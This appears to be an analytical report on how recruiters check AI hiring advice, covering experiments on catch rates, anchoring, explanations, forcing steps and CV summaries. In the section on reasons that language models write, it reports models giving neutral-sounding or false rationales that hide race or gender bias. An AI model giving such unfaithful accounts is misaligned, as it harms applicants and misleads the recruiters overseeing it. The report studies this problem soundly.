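The experiment's tables give weak support to two claims often made about it. The paper's abstract says that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved, but their lead over the unaided group did not grow during the main task (3.3 points in the first half and 3.1 in the second), so any such learning must have happened during practice. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* says that recruiters with the good AI did worse than those with none, but their estimated performance was slightly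 better.

Recruiters who described themselves as experienced gained 3.1 points from the 75% accurate AI, while the others gained 0.4. But with the perfect AI, the experienced group gained 10.9 points and the others 16.8. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters thinking more independently, which helps with a poor AI and hurts with an excellent one.

### Collins's objections

In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), the economist Jason Collins draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers and would take the recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He points out that the 85% accurate AI working alone would have beaten every team that had an imperfect AI by about ten points. The recruiters who used it intervened often enough to lower its accuracy to 74%. Those with the 75% accurate AI put in more effort but improved on its accuracy by almost nothing.

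That conclusion fits this task better than hiring in general. The recruiters had to predict a test score from the file alone, without a phone call with the hiring manager or any other private knowledge. Still, Collins is right that a comparison between two teams is a poor guide to policy if it leaves out the AI working alone.

Collins also objects that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. One group read that the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that it had performed "well" and made "some". He suspects that the numbers had no effect and that this wording may have caused the difference between the groups. If so, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it in more modest terms. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result for time.

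Nobody seems to have published a replication or a later version of the paper. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a look back at the study from the HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, still cites the 2022 working paper.

### How many errors the recruiters caught

Dell'Acqua doesn't report catch rates, but we can estimate them from his tables. The calculation is ours, not his, and it treats his regression coefficients as plain percentages. Again, p is the AI's accuracy, c is the catch rate and f is the false override rate. The share of files on which recruiters follow the AI is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c), and the share on which they are right is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c. Subtracting the share followed from the share right gives (1 − p)(2c − 1). We can solve this for c, then use either share to find f.

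When the AI was 85% accurate, recruiters caught about 52% of its faulty advice and overrode 22% of its sound advice. Over 1,000 files, they would fix 78 errors and introduce 184. When the AI was 75% accurate, they caught about 95% of the faulty advice and overrode 31% of the sound advice, which would fix 236 errors and introduce 232 over the same number of files.

With a perfect AI, recruiters should be right exactly as often as they follow its advice. In the tables, they followed it 84.9% of the time and were right 84.8% of the time, which supports the method. Even so, a 95% catch rate is implausibly high. These recruiters judged only 72% of files correctly without AI, and according to the instructions, the AI's mistakes were close calls. In medicine, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught only a quarter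 to a third of the errors researchers had planted.

The rate at which recruiters followed the weaker AI also looks oddly low. They agreed with it on 53% of files, but someone who never saw its advice and was right 72% of the time would agree with it on about 61%, if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. Perhaps the recruiters deliberately contradicted it, or perhaps the regression understates how often they followed it. If the true figure were 61%, the catch rate would be 79%. The estimates do suggest that recruiters with the weaker AI overrode more of its advice, both sound and faulty, but are too fragile to show that these recruiters had become so much better at telling sound advice from faulty advice.

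### Rare errors and wandering attention

Weighing costs and benefits is one reason people miss errors, and the rarity of errors is another. Psychologists have long known that people overlook rare things more often than common ones, even with no AI involved. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the classic experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, and researchers have found it hard to reduce. In the example of 1,000 applicants, about one rejection in 45 was wrong, which is within the range these studies cover.

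*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one (g = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items (d′) did not reliably change. The true shift in threshold is probably smaller, because the less precise studies reported larger effects. Experts were no more resistant to the effect than novices.

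Part of that shift is reasonable, because recruiters should need stronger reasons to override a very accurate AI. But the shift is harmful when missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm.

In these experiments, the shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, since nearly every answer confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Recruiters rarely get such feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the problem for them. Caruso and colleagues also describe sorting tasks in which people without feedback shifted the other way, widening a category to include more cases as it became rarer. A recruiter might likewise begin to see faults in sound advice once real faults became scarce, and so wrongly override it more often.

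A second reviewer may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. When 25% of the cells were cancerous, voting helped, as it usually does. Similarly, several recruiters who all expect the AI to be right can approve the same mistake.

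Another explanation is inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times, and asked them after one search in four whether their thoughts had been on the task. The T appeared in half of the displays for one group and in a tenth for the other. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. This is hard to explain by a change of threshold alone, although people whose minds are wandering will tend to press "nothing here", which can look like caution in the data. The two explanations call for different remedies, because telling a recruiter whose mind is wandering to be more suspicious will not help much.

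People check less well after long error-free runs and during long shifts. In aviation, *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people get worse at noticing rare signals the longer they watch, and that operators of very reliable systems come to underestimate the chance of failure. In medical imaging, *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* lists overload, complexity and fatigue as aggravating conditions. Dell'Acqua's recruiters showed no sign of tiring, as the unaided group's accuracy rose from 70.9% in the first half of the main task to 73.8% in the second. But they worked for only an hour, much less time than a recruiter needs to get through several hundred applications.

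People also choose to check less. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI tools said they skimmed when rushed or when little seemed to depend on the result. One began verifying again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". A more accurate tool gives users fewer such reminders to check, and recruiters may get none because they can't tell which applicants were wrongly rejected.

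### How the advice itself misleads

Even a recruiter who reads the file carefully may already have the AI's verdict in mind. This can lead to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one sees. For example, a recruiter who sees a score of 4 out of 10 at the top of the screen may notice a gap in employment but miss the relevant project below it.

Most evidence that checking weakens as the AI improves comes from outside hiring. In mammography, *The message matters* reports that when software fails to mark a cancer, readers miss it more often than they would without the software. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* adds that the harm is greater when the marks appear at the start than when they appear after the reader's own first decision, which suggests that seeing the advice first has an effect. Simple inattention could also explain part of the increase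 in missed cancers.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on questions where the AI had low confidence, people adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion reached the right answer only 29% of the time, compared with 22% for those who accepted it. The AI was unsure about these questions because they were hard, and they were hard for people too.

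Better AI can also mislead people who still check carefully. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) models a worker who forms an opinion, sees the AI's recommendation, and treats the two as independent evidence when they partly rest on the same facts. It shows that a more capable AI can make such a worker less accurate. For example, if a recruiter likes a CV because it repeats the wording of the advert, and the AI gives it a high score for the same reason, their agreement adds little evidence. A recruiter who takes the score as confirmation counts the wording twice.

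Bennouna also found the opposite fault, giving AI too little weight. In data from people answering questions with AI help, they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found both faults in one fact-checking experiment. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, yet still gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. The same combination would explain how Dell'Acqua's recruiters, using the 85%-accurate AI, could miss about half of its errors while rejecting more than a fifth of its good advice.

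### Whether a weaker AI would help

Dell'Acqua concludes that getting the best results from people and AI together "may require lower quality AI". Wharton likewise lists preferring less reliable AI as one rational response to the rising cost of vigilance. The evidence doesn't support choosing less reliable AI for hiring.

The supposed gain from using the weaker AI is one percentage point of accuracy, which could easily be chance, and a borderline result on a scale that mixes in confidence. The better AI is 85% accurate on its own. Recruiters with the 75% AI rejected an estimated 31% of its sound advice, and at that rate even a recruiter who caught every error would reach only 77%. A recruiter who rejected just 10% of sound advice would still have to catch 70% of the weaker AI's errors to match the better AI. Recruiters also take longer with the weaker AI, and ten extra seconds on each of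 600 applications adds up to an hour and forty minutes.

Most of the damage would occur among applicants whose files nobody reads. In the vacancy with 600 applicants, a cutoff removed 450 before the manager opened a file. If the tool's accuracy on those 450 files fell from 85% to 75%, it would get 45 more of them wrong, and even an alert manager could not correct these errors without seeing the files.

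A weaker aid doesn't reliably restore attention either. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an aid may be worse than none if its reliability is below about 70 to 75%. The weaker AI in the recruiter experiment was already in that range.

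Weakening the AI would make more sense if recruiters read every file, their checks were nearly always right, and their time cost little. Dell'Acqua's model has these conditions, but few employers sorting applications meet them. In his discussion, he favours "custom AI" that keeps people engaged over AI that is merely worse, and the HBS AI Institute says he does not recommend simply deploying poorer models.

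Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, suggest changing what people believe about the AI without changing the AI itself. In their model, workers divide limited time between projects and can use any time the AI saves to complete more of them. A better AI always raises total output if workers judge its ability correctly. Output can fall only if they overestimate the AI and reduce their effort too much; underestimating it only makes the gains smaller. This approach is theoretical and has not yet been tested in an experiment, but it avoids reducing accuracy on the files that no recruiter reads.

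Another alternative, from Wharton, is to make the AI's failures easier to predict. If an AI is reliably good at checking licences and reliably poor at judging career changes, the recruiter knows where to look for mistakes. The recruiter would have to search every file if the same number of mistakes were scattered at random.

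## Explanations and the evidence shown with a recommendation

An explanation is meant to show the recruiter where to look for a mistake in the AI's advice about a single applicant, as a predictable pattern of failures does for a whole system. The recruiter compares the AI's reasons with the CV, and a mismatch shows that something is wrong. This works only if the reasons include a claim that the CV can contradict, and if the recruiter finds the relevant passage, notices the conflict and acts on it.

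### One faulty rejection, shown four ways

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested AI screeners on 14 jobs. One was for a backend software engineer, who needed backend experience and three skills: building APIs (connections between programs), SQL (a language for querying databases) and automated testing. Suppose an applicant for this job meets all four requirements. The second page of the CV mentions designing PostgreSQL tables, which is SQL work, but the AI misses this and recommends rejection. The recruiter might see that advice in any of these forms:

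| Display | What the recruiter sees | What checking takes |
|---|---|---|
| Bare score | 4 out of 10 | Reading the whole CV against all four requirements |
| Highlighted CV (heatmap) | "API" and "testing" in dark shading, the PostgreSQL line in pale shading | Reading the whole CV, because the shading shows which words counted but not what the AI concluded from them |
| Bar for each criterion | Experience, APIs and testing at 100%, SQL at 0% | Searching the CV for database work |
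| Written rationale | "Solid API experience, but no evidence of SQL" | Searching the CV for database work |

The bars and the rationale both show a specific gap, so the recruiter has only one thing to look for, and the PostgreSQL line is enough to check it. The pale shading on that line is some help, but only to a recruiter who has already found the line and knows it matters. A vaguer rationale, such as "lacks the depth for this role", would be no easier to check than the score alone.

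Even a specific reason saves less effort than it seems to, because the recruiter has to search the whole CV to confirm it. The recruiter can stop early only if the AI is wrong and the CV does mention PostgreSQL. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, only about one rejection in 45 was wrong, so nearly all of these searches would find no mention of the missing skill.

Faulty advice can also come with a true reason. The developer whom Talenteria's software labelled "No match" really hadn't listed Java or C#. The mistake was treating both as essential, which a recruiter would find only by comparing the reason with what the job needs.

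### Cecil's experiments on CV screening

The most direct test of explanations in hiring comes from *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024), which reports five online experiments with 1,403 students and HR employees. Participants played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car-industry company. Each participant checked 16 two-page CVs against a list of criteria and judged each applicant suitable or unsuitable. Half of the applicants met the criteria.

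A control group in each experiment got no advice. Everyone else got advice on every CV, and 75% of it was right. The researchers chose at random which CVs got faulty advice, so it didn't fall mainly on the hard ones.

The paper's averages are enough to calculate the catch rate c (participants' accuracy when the advice was faulty) and the false override rate f (their error rate when it was sound). Each rate below pools the results of all participants in an experiment who received advice, with or without an explanation.

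| Experiment | Accuracy with no advice | c | f | c/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: 370 students, 45 seconds per CV | 68% | 58% | 27% | 2.1 |
| 1b: 242 HR employees, 45 seconds | 68% | 56% | 29% | 2.0 |
| 2a: 328 students, heatmaps, 60 seconds | 71% | 61% | 22% | 2.8 |
| 2b: 143 students, heatmaps, no time limit | 73% | 62% | 23% | 2.7 |
| 2c: 320 students, criterion bars | 72% | 63% | 23% | 2.7 |

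HR employees who saw the AI's advice caught 56% of the faulty recommendations. The control group, who saw no advice, judged 68% of CVs correctly, so their answers would have contradicted 68% of the faulty recommendations. Seeing faulty advice therefore lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, or about one extra mistake for every eight pieces of faulty advice. Correct advice raised accuracy from 68% to 71%. Because correct advice was three times as common, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and HR employees with AI advice were as accurate overall as those without it.

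None of the five experiments reached the break-even ratio of 3 for an AI that is 75% accurate. The best group averaged 74.4% accuracy, so following all the advice would have been slightly better than reviewing it.

The first two experiments also tested whether people treat advice differently when it comes from software. Some participants were told that a new colleague had prescreened the CVs, and others that a newly installed AI program had. Students did a little better with the colleague's advice (70.4% against 67.4%), but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for factors such as attitudes to AI. HR employees showed no significant difference. Knowing that advice comes from an AI doesn't seem to make people in HR more careful with it.

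On average, people rated faulty advice as slightly less useful and trustworthy than sound advice. But those who followed the faulty advice rated it about as highly as sound advice, which suggests they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

### What the heatmaps and bars changed

The last three experiments compared AI advice with and without an explanation. The first used heatmaps that shaded words in the CV according to their importance to the AI's recommendation. Some participants found the heatmaps overwhelming and others still felt rushed at 60 seconds per CV, so the researchers repeated the experiment with no time limit. In the third experiment, they replaced the heatmaps with a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red otherwise, as some commercial CV tools do.

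The paper does not give separate catch rates for people with and without explanations, but its regressions imply approximate ones:

| Explanation | c without | c with | f without | f with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds | 59% | 64% | 21% | 22% |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 66% | 59% | 24% | 21% |
| Criterion bars | 62% | 64% | 23% | 22% |

None of the differences in c was statistically significant, and they went in opposite directions in the two heatmap experiments. With no time limit, people who saw heatmaps seem to have followed more of the advice, both sound and faulty. Their sensitivity, d′, was about 1.0, compared with 1.1 for people without heatmaps, so any change was in how suspicious they were, not in how well they told good advice from bad. These experiments could have missed an improvement of a few points; the one without a time limit included only 95 people who received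 advice.

In the 60-second experiment, people who saw heatmaps with the advice were significantly more accurate than the control group, at 74.4% against 70.6%. But people who got the same advice without heatmaps scored 73.7%, so most of the gain came from the advice itself.

The bars had a clearer effect on confidence. When the advice was faulty, people who saw bars rated their confidence in their decisions about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale than people who got advice alone. When the advice was sound, the bars made almost no difference. Cecil and colleagues suggest that the bars made faulty advice easier to detect, so people felt surer about overriding it. But the bars barely changed how often people caught faulty advice, and people who saw them still got more than a third of these decisions wrong.

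Most participants were students, and their mistakes had no consequences for anyone. But the setting made explanations more likely to help in one respect, because each applicant either met the listed criteria or didn't, and participants could in principle have checked every judgement against the CV. Real recruiters also have to judge qualities like potential, which they can't verify from a CV.

### When explanations have helped

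Explanations have reduced overreliance in other tasks. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) start from the same trade-off between effort and benefit as Dell'Acqua's model. They argue that if checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task alone, many people will accept the advice without checking it. An explanation should therefore help when it makes checking the advice take much less work than deciding unaided.

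They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Anyone who traced the path could catch the error without solving the maze.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, because solving them alone was slow and tracing the path was still fairly quick. Describing the path in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when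 a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Explanations that make recommendations easier to check could help recruiters catch more errors. In Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters using the 82% accurate AI, an explanation that reduced the effort of checking from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the share of files checked from 39% to 58% and the share of errors caught from 76% to 91%. These estimates assume that checks are always right.

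*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews other researchers' experiments and reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, and that how accurately it describes the AI's reasoning matters little. Of the 29 tests it lists, five used explanations that allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together beat either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the advice and a confidence score also beat either alone, so the explanations may have added nothing.

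Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. None of the tests involved hiring. The five successes came from mazes and question-answering tasks, in which a path or a quoted passage can prove that an answer is right.

### Does the cost of checking explain the hiring results?

The account fits the heatmaps well. A recruiter can see from the shading that the AI gave weight to the word "automotive", but not whether the applicant has enough automotive experience. To find that out, the recruiter has to read the CV, as they would have without the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they didn't test highlights of this kind, which mark influential words without showing how the answer follows from them.

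The result for the bars is harder to explain, because they point to particular criteria and should have saved some effort. They may have saved very little, because green and red bars can both be wrong. A careful participant therefore had to look up every criterion in a two-page CV, which amounts to doing the whole task. Or participants may have had little reason to make the effort, since their answers had no consequences.

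A third possibility is that people looked in the right place and still judged wrongly. Participants without advice misjudged 27% of the CVs with unlimited time and 29% with 60 seconds. The difference is small, so the problem may have been the judgement itself, in which case a display that only speeds up checking wouldn't fix it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because Cecil and colleagues did not measure whether participants checked a bar or how long they took to check it.

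A weakness of this account is that when an explanation fails to help, people can always say afterwards that checking must have taken too much effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that highlighted paths would help on medium mazes, and when they didn't, suggested that those mazes weren't hard enough. An employer can avoid this guesswork by timing recruiters as they check known errors with and without the explanation. If the times are about the same, the account gives no reason to expect the explanation to help.

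Explanations also don't help if recruiters don't open them. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, gave participants a dashboard with an AI ranking of applicants and more detailed information they could click to see. Participants looked more at applicants near the top, so recruiters are least likely to read the explanations for applicants whom the AI has wrongly ranked low. Participants who spread their attention more evenly also searched more intensively and made better selections, but this may partly reflect their diligence, since they chose how to search.

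### Reasons that language models write

Many hiring tools now use language models, which can write a fluent reason for any recommendation. The reason can be false, meaning the CV contradicts it, or unfaithful, meaning it misdescribes what led to the recommendation. Recruiters can catch a false reason by checking it against the CV, but this check may not reveal an unfaithful one, because everything it says about the candidate may be true.

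False reasons can be common. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), small open models picked one candidate from several short profiles and described what a rejected profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were about something the profile did contain. The "candidates" were entries in a question-answering dataset, such as films, and larger models may do better, so this isn't an estimate for commercial hiring tools. But the PostgreSQL example involves the same kind of error, which a recruiter could catch with one search.

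Rastogi also tested whether the stated reasons had influenced the choice by adding the supposedly missing fact to the profile and asking again. In one of three designs, this moved the choice towards that candidate clearly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. In the other two, the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion. An employer could run a similar test on its own tool by adding a line about SQL to the rejected CV and scoring both versions several times. If the average score doesn't change, the lack of SQL probably wasn't the reason for the rejection.

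*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) divides unfaithful explanations into incomplete ones, which omit factors that influenced the answer, and unsound ones, which cite factors that didn't. In its example, a model compares two applicants for a nursing job and gives 26% to a 54-year-old man and 74% to a 26-year-old woman. An explanation that mentioned only the woman's problem-solving skills would be incomplete if age or gender had affected the answer, but nothing in her application would contradict it.

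*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found bias in hiring decisions by several commercial and open models that the models' written reasoning did not reveal. When the instructions included realistic details, such as a company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12% between otherwise similar applicants of different race or gender. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons for their decisions. Comparing each reason with the applicant's CV would not have exposed the bias, because the reasons left out the influence of race or gender.

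Fluent reasons may also fail to distinguish between applicants. *You Are Rejected!* (2025) had nine models act as HR managers, read completed hiring questionnaires, and write pros, cons and a recommendation. None rated any candidate "Not Recommended", and two gave every candidate the top rating. A recruiter who reads such reviews one at a time could not notice this pattern.

### What a CV summary leaves out

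A summary can mislead a recruiter even more easily than a stated reason, because people often read it instead of the CV. If the summary of the PostgreSQL applicant covers only APIs and testing, it is accurate but omits the evidence that would have shown the rejection was wrong.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of artificial CVs, changing only the applicant's name between versions. Each summary had three factual sentences, which had to come from the CV, and a fourth that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. The CVs supported most of the factual sentences well, and these sentences changed little with the name. But each CV listed at least eight work tasks, so three sentences had to compress them or leave some out, and checking whether the CV supports each sentence would not detect the omission of an important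 task.

The assessments were less stable. For the same chief executive applicant under two names, one version described "the ability to direct staff", while the other listed staff management and fiscal accountability as if they were established facts. Two AI judges then scored applicants from 1 to 10 for fit. When the judge GPT-4o-mini read the CVs themselves, its scores for one applicant under eight different names differed by two points or more in 5.4% of cases. This rose to 14% when it read only the assessment sentence, but was 5.9% when it read the full summary. The factual sentences therefore seem to have made the judge's scores more consistent, though less so for applicants whose assessments varied most.

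No name group gained consistently from these shifts, and most of the unstable cases also changed when the model summarised the same CV twice under the same name. The wording is therefore partly arbitrary, and a recruiter who sees only one version can't tell that it is. Nghiem and colleagues did not test human readers, who may react more or less strongly to a phrase than an AI judge does. An employer would lose little by leaving out the assessment sentence, since judging fit is already the recruiter's job.

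### Linking each claim to the CV

A more promising display lists each requirement, shows whether the applicant meets it and links to the supporting passage in the CV. The recruiter can then check "SQL: met" by reading one line instead of two pages, much as people in the maze studies could check an answer by tracing a path instead of solving the maze.

Links would be especially useful against an error that Roy and colleagues found. They wrote CVs that met every requirement for a job, then removed the evidence for some requirements and had four models mark each requirement as present, absent or unclear. All four reliably detected an added qualification, but when the researchers removed three required ones, the worst model detected 26% of the removals and the best 87%. With all three required skills gone, the worst model lowered its average score for the backend engineer from 72 to 59.5 but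 still recommended shortlisting the applicant every time. If the tool had to link each "present" to a passage in the CV, it would have no suitable passage for a missing qualification, and the recruiter could see that at once.

It is unknown whether recruiters would use the links. Roy and colleagues argue that reviewers need the source evidence, a defined checking task and the authority to act on what they find, but they did not test this with people. The closest support comes from the question-answering studies that Fok and Weld list, in which quoted passages let people verify answers. Those passages came from trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Applicants write their own CVs, so a recruiter can use a link to confirm that a CV mentions SQL, but not that the applicant is good at it.

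Rejections would remain harder to check, because a missing skill has no passage to link to. For each requirement marked "not met", the tool could show the closest passages it found. The PostgreSQL line might then appear beside "SQL: not met", and the recruiter would see the mistake in seconds. If the tool missed that line, the recruiter would still have to read the whole CV.

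## Deciding before seeing the advice, and other added steps

A display that puts the PostgreSQL line beside "SQL: not met" helps only a recruiter who looks at it before accepting the rejection. Some designs therefore add a step that makes the recruiter think about the applicant before or while reading the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls such steps cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty diagnosis.

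### The designs, screen by screen

| Design | Sequence of screens | Cause of overreliance it acts on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate first | CV, recruiter's rating, AI's advice, final decision | Anchoring on the AI's verdict | The recruiter hurries the first rating, or won't change it |
| Advice on request | CV with a "show advice" button, advice after a click, decision | Accepting advice without forming a view | The recruiter clicks every time, or never |
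| Advice on disagreement | CV, recruiter's rating, advice only if it differs, decision | Anchoring | Recruiter and AI make the same mistake, so no advice appears |
| Delay | CV with a countdown, advice, decision | Haste | The recruiter reads email until the countdown ends |
| Evidence for and against | CV and advice, two text boxes, decision | Skipping the search for evidence | The recruiter pastes in stock phrases |
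| Options or counterargument | CV, a case for interview and a case for rejection, decision | Considering only the AI's answer | The AI leaves the same fact out of both cases |

The AI missed the backend engineer's SQL work and gave a rating of 4. A recruiter who has already read both pages of the CV and given an 8 will notice the difference and may look again, but one who skims the first page and enters a 5 can complete the step without learning anything. Where the form has a text box for reasons, "lacks technical depth" would fit almost any rejected applicant. Asking for a line from the CV makes the form harder to fill in without reading. If the AI overlooked the PostgreSQL line, its counterargument in favor of an interview will probably leave that line out too.

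Most of these steps give recruiters no new information, so they may only make recruiters more suspicious of the AI's advice unless the extra effort goes into examining the evidence.

### An early test, with plates of food

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some participants worked without the AI, and some saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after clicking a button, giving their own answer, or waiting 30 seconds.

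| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the advice was faulty | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed faulty advice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps raised the share of AI errors people caught from 36% to 52%. Only 27% of answers were right, because people who overrode the AI often picked another wrong ingredient from the ten or so available. On these meals, people still did much better without any AI.

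Overall accuracy barely changed. Given that a quarter of the advice was faulty, the averages imply that people who got sound advice were right about 72% of the time without a forcing step and 67% with one. The false override rate therefore seems to have risen from about 28% to 33%. Because sound advice was three times as common as faulty advice, this rise cancelled most of the gain on faulty advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues also interpret the experiment as showing that people relied less on correct advice. Both groups scored far below the 75% the AI would have scored alone.

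Participants rated the system as more complex with a forcing step (2.95 on a five-point scale) than without one (2.64). Their trust and wish to use the system again were slightly lower, but not significantly, and they found the task no harder. The paper's abstract describes a stronger trade-off, in which the designs that most reduced overreliance got the worst ratings. This claim rests mainly on a correlation, in which people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when its advice was faulty. The button, the first answer and the wait did not differ significantly in effect, so the experiment doesn't show which an employer should choose.

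The benefit may also depend on a person's "need for cognition", the psychological term for how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the advice was faulty, participants high in this trait improved from 2% to 11% on the full task, which included picking the best replacement, while the others improved from 3% to 6%. But both groups improved by about 20 points at finding the ingredient to remove. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that later work also found effects that varied with this trait.

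### Ranking applicants before or after the recruiter does

Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, tested when to show advice in a hiring task. They asked 122 people, 71% of them students, to play a hiring manager at a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, participants could listen to roughly one-minute recordings of six applicants introducing themselves, and then chose one to hire. One group saw an automated ranking of the applicants before the recordings. Another group chose someone first, then saw the ranking and could switch. A third group got no ranking.

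The ranking was always right, so the experiment could not measure how often people catch faulty advice. The task was also too easy to show whether people who decide first reject more sound advice. By the last two rounds, nearly everyone chose one of the two best applicants, and the ranking did not significantly improve accuracy.

Deciding before seeing the ranking added an average of 17 seconds per round, or about three seconds per applicant, compared with seeing it at the start, and the difference was not significant. But the group that saw the ranking at the start was listening to the recordings too. Judging every applicant first would add far more time for a recruiter who would normally read only the AI's top few files. All the groups also sped up, averaging about four and a half minutes in the last round. That is less than the six recordings would take to play in full, so even people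 who had to choose before seeing the ranking were probably skipping parts.

The clearest benefits of deciding first were that participants were more satisfied with their choices and gained more confidence in their own ability to select staff. Langer and colleagues suggest that these participants treated the ranking as feedback, since it confirmed their first choice 84% of the time. But a recruiter who had made the same mistake as a faulty ranking would feel just as reassured.

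### Advice on request and advice on disagreement

A more recent paper, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, much as a border guard compares a traveller with a passport photo. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. None of the new designs made people significantly more accurate overall than showing the advice at once.

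In the first experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the advice, and did so for 27% of the pairs. Showing advice only on request led to more errors than showing it immediately when the AI was right. It led to somewhat fewer when the AI was wrong, but this difference could be chance because there were so few faulty predictions. People who asked for advice tended to follow it, right or wrong, presumably because they asked when they were unsure.

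In the second experiment, all participants saw the advice and could ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. They asked for the score on 13% of pairs and followed the advice less often when they did. They seem to have asked for it when they already doubted the AI, and they kept doubting it even when it was right.

The third experiment had 86 participants. In one condition they made their own decision first, and the AI's answer appeared only if it differed. The published percentages are detailed enough to calculate both rates, counting every pair, including those for which no advice appeared:

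| | Advice at once | Advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate c | 72% | 62% |
| False override rate f | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| c/f (break-even is 12.3) | 11.9 | 14.4 |
| Final accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Showing people the AI's advice only when it disagreed with their own decision made them catch fewer errors, although such steps are meant to help them catch more. Their accuracy still rose slightly because they also rejected sound advice less often, and this AI gave sound advice more than twelve times as often as faulty advice. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people told sound advice from faulty advice, was about 2.1 when they saw the advice at once and 2.0 when they saw it only on disagreement, so the design mostly changed how readily they sided with the AI.

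Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. This fits what people did when the AI contradicted them. They kept their first answer in 84% of the cases where the AI was wrong, but also in 41% of those where it was right. The conclusion doesn't cover cases where the AI agreed with a person's first answer. People's first answers were wrong on 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, compared with 11% of the rest. The same pairs tended to be hard for both, and when a person and the AI made the same mistake, the design gave no warning.

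Face matching resembles CV screening in that people make a yes-or-no decision about one stranger after another, the AI is more accurate than they are, and its errors are rare. But in face matching all the evidence fits on one screen and takes seconds to judge, whereas the decisive line in a CV may be on page two. Each pair of faces also has a definite answer, and the participants weren't professionals. In hiring, the recruiter and the AI may make the same mistake more often, because a CV that copies the job advert's wording can get a high rating from both.

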